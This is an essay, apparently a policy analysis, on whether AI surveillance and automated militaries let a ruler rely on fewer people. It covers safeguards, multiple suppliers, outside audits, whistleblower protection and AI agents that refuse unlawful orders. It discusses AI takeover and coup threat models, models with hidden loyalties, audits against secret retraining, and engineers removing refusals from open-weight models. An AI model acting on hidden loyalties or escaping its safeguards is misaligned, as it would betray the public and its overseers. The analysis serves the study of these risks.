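In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw an early-warning system report an American missile launch, decided that the report was false, and did not alert his superiors. His judgement may have mattered a great deal. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, thinks people have someone like Petrov in mind when they ask for a "human in the loop", and warns that having one doesn't remove the dangers of AI weapons. Petrov shows how much power a person can have when they stand almost alone between a sensor and a decision, but he is a poor example of resistance, because he doubted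 a machine and his superiors didn't want to start a nuclear war by mistake either.

### Rulers still need other people

Lian expects the costs of coercion to rise in unexpected ways. One way could be that better recognition creates more work for the police, who still have to make the arrests. If a system identifies 5,000 people at a banned march and each arrest takes two officers half a day, arresting them all takes 5,000 officer-days. Identifying twice as many people would double that work, and each officer added to do it might choose to let people go.

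In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) makes the physical side of this argument from experience as a US military company commander responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. A swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of this equipment, even with control of the internet and the power grid, because it is mostly offline, locked up and operated by people. Today's attack drones, for example, need crews to load them onto catapults. The United States also has more than two million troops at home and on some 750 bases abroad. Armed forces change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

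Steckler argues against the idea that a rogue AI could overthrow a government. A ruler is in a much stronger position, because a ruler already commands the helicopters and only needs their crews to obey. Steckler's evidence is good on how many people an army still needs, but it can't show that those people would refuse a ruler's orders. It also applies best to a large army with old equipment. A ruler who wants to frighten one city could do it with a few hundred drones and the people to launch them.

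China shows why a ruler might want to depend on fewer people. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone. The one who remains made a career of disciplinary investigations and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim attributes both the purges and the army's growing interest in AI to the same distrust.

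The army's official newspaper keeps insisting that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles and found 45 that asserted the commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations in 2018, and 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. As Lim says, the count is evidence of the army's official position. It doesn't show what officers think. The position gives the public little protection, since a human commander with final authority can still order troops to fire on a crowd. But a ruler who wanted to do without commanders would have to contradict what the army has printed for years.

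### How few people could end up in control

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could replace officials and soldiers, that systems others trust could have hidden loyalties, and that a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself. A trusted team could help install the replacements or hidden loyalties, since the people who retrain a model can change whom it serves.

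Their remedies are meant to prevent any small group from having that much control. They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that governments write rules for lawful use before deploying the systems widely. They also want independent experts to test models for secret loyalties. Several organisations would have access to the strongest capabilities, and governments would buy AI from more than one supplier, including for the armed forces.

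Forethought, the research group that published the report, also published nonplus's estimate of about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions will be met would put the chance of such control arising this way at about 12%. Steckler's objections hardly contradict the estimate, because they concern today's armies and it covers the rest of the century.

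The 25 people are those who give the orders, so the figure is not an estimate of the trusted team's size. A dozen engineers could maintain the system for a single ruler without having a say in anything. The two largest routes in the estimate are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Laws that restrain a ruler would do little in the first case, because the autocracy never had them, but could matter a great deal in the second, because the elected leader would have to get around them first.

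### Three safeguards from nuclear weapons

Governments have dealt with a similar problem with nuclear weapons, since a few people control enough of them to kill hundreds of millions. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) groups nuclear states' safeguards into three types and proposes them for military AI.

*Integrity of command* ensures that weapons respond only to genuine orders, for example by checking a cryptographic code. *Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, and avoids any weakness shared by all its parts. *Soundness of command* checks the orders themselves, either by requiring more than one party to agree before the force is committed or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

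For a retraining pipeline, integrity could mean that a drone rejects any model without a valid signature. Containment could mean that the northern and southern drones use separate keys, so a stolen key would put only half of them at risk. Soundness could mean that a judge has to approve any change in the kinds of people the cameras are set to detect.

Torges points out that commanders have good reason to fund integrity and containment, because these keep them in control. They often resist soundness because it constrains them, and it usually can't be introduced without their agreement. An autocrat would probably adopt signatures and separate keys gladly. Both would make it harder for an enemy to hijack the system, and also harder for a single engineer to disable its surveillance to help the protesters. Two of the three safeguards, integrity and containment, can therefore strengthen a ruler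 against the trusted team.

Even in a democracy, the check on the leader can be weak. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine gives the president authority over nuclear operations and requires nuclear command to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. All five requirements concern how reliably the system carries out a decision, not whether the decision is lawful.

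If a retraining cycle takes six days, a lawyer who spends two hours reviewing each release delays it very little. Nuclear planners have a stronger argument against a second approval, because a leader may have only minutes to respond to a missile attack. A legislature could make the lawyer's review a condition of funding the system. In an established autocracy, nobody can impose such a check, except perhaps a ruling committee whose members fear one another. They might require two signatures so that none of them could turn the cameras on the rest, but that would protect only the committee.

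### Separate suppliers

Having several suppliers can make a ruler stronger or weaker, depending on whether the state needs just one of them or all of them. Suppose that each of four companies independently has a 20% chance of refusing an unlawful update. If any one of them can do the work, the ruler fails only when all four refuse, and the chance of that is less than 0.2%. If all four have to approve the update, the chance that at least one blocks it is 59%.

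Governments that want reliable service avoid depending on a single supplier, as Moscow did with its cameras and the Pentagon now does with its language models. This is easy with language models because the leading ones are similar. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another.

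Davidson and colleagues recommend several suppliers to guard against a different danger, that a single company could control the whole army through a hidden loyalty. Cotra also worries that the leading company could become too powerful. Both dangers are real, and a rule that reduces one can make the other worse. A democracy could partly guard against both by buying models from several companies and giving the test images to a separate organisation that must approve every update. An autocrat could copy the arrangement, but the separate organisation would answer to the autocrat too.

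### Outside audit

An outside auditor could keep a set of test images that the trusted team never sees and run every new model on it. If the images included opposition rallies and picket lines, the auditor could check whether someone had trained the model to single them out. The auditor could also compare the watchlist with court orders. These checks would catch abuses by the ruler as well as sabotage by the engineers, as long as someone other than the ruler received the results.

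That condition is hard to meet even in democracies. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Görgen is a critic of self-regulation, and the commitment covers AI companies in general, not police cameras specifically. Still, a government that doesn't ask to see its suppliers' audits is unlikely to volunteer to be audited itself.

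In an established autocracy, an audit would probably help the ruler, because the auditors would tell the ruler which engineers had been slow to retrain a model or had secretly weakened it.

### Protected reporting

An engineer who sees an abuse needs someone to report it to. The political theorist Rahul Sagar considers whistleblowing the best available way to monitor state secrecy, despite its drawbacks, according to a 2013 New Statesman review of his book. His ideal whistleblower is cautious, and goes to the boss first and to the press only later.

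That advice suits a large ministry better than a team of 12. On a team that small, an engineer who complains to the boss will be the first suspect if the story later appears in a newspaper. Team members need a way to report directly to a judge or a parliamentary committee with clearance to see the evidence. They would also need protection if they report in good faith and turn out to be wrong, because an engineer who knows one part of the pipeline may misread another.

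Legal protection for officials who speak out is patchy or absent. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court rejected a free-speech claim by a government employee who had suffered retaliation for criticising abuses in a prosecutor's office. Even a right to report in confidence gives officials little protection if their employer's software scans every message. Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that the laws protecting officials' independence need updating now that governments can search their staff's data for signs of disloyalty.

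In a democracy, such laws could at least raise the very low chance that someone on a small team leaks. In an autocracy, an engineer's best protection is to leave the country, so travel bans on technical staff matter to the public as well as to the ruler.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI agents do most of the retraining, they could also refuse some requests. An agent could decline to train a model to recognise an opposition party's badges unless it had a court order. This would partly replace the human check that automation removes. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI eliminates those constraints. Torges likewise describes soldiers' limited room to question or refuse orders as a safety valve that disappears when loyal machines replace them.

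An agent that refuses orders has some advantages over an engineer who does. Nobody can bribe it or arrest its children, and all its copies would refuse at once, so the ruler couldn't turn to another copy. But if it mistook a lawful order for an unlawful one in the middle of a war, every copy would make the same mistake, whereas twelve engineers would probably disagree and some would keep working. Torges's narrow criteria are important because an agent that refuses only clear violations of written law will seldom leave an army without working drones, though it will let many bad orders through.

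The developers would also decide, in effect, which orders a government can carry out. In a democracy, a legislature could write the rules and courts could settle disputes about them. The legislature would have to write the rules before a crisis, because an elected leader who already controls the agents can have them retrained.

In an established autocracy, the law does little to restrain the ruler, because it usually permits what the ruler wants. Chinese police do not break Chinese law when they match a face at a checkpoint in Xinjiang. A foreign developer could train its agents to refuse such work on human rights grounds, even where local law allows it. But the ruler could download an open-weight model and pay engineers to remove its refusals, and those engineers would then be part of the trusted team.
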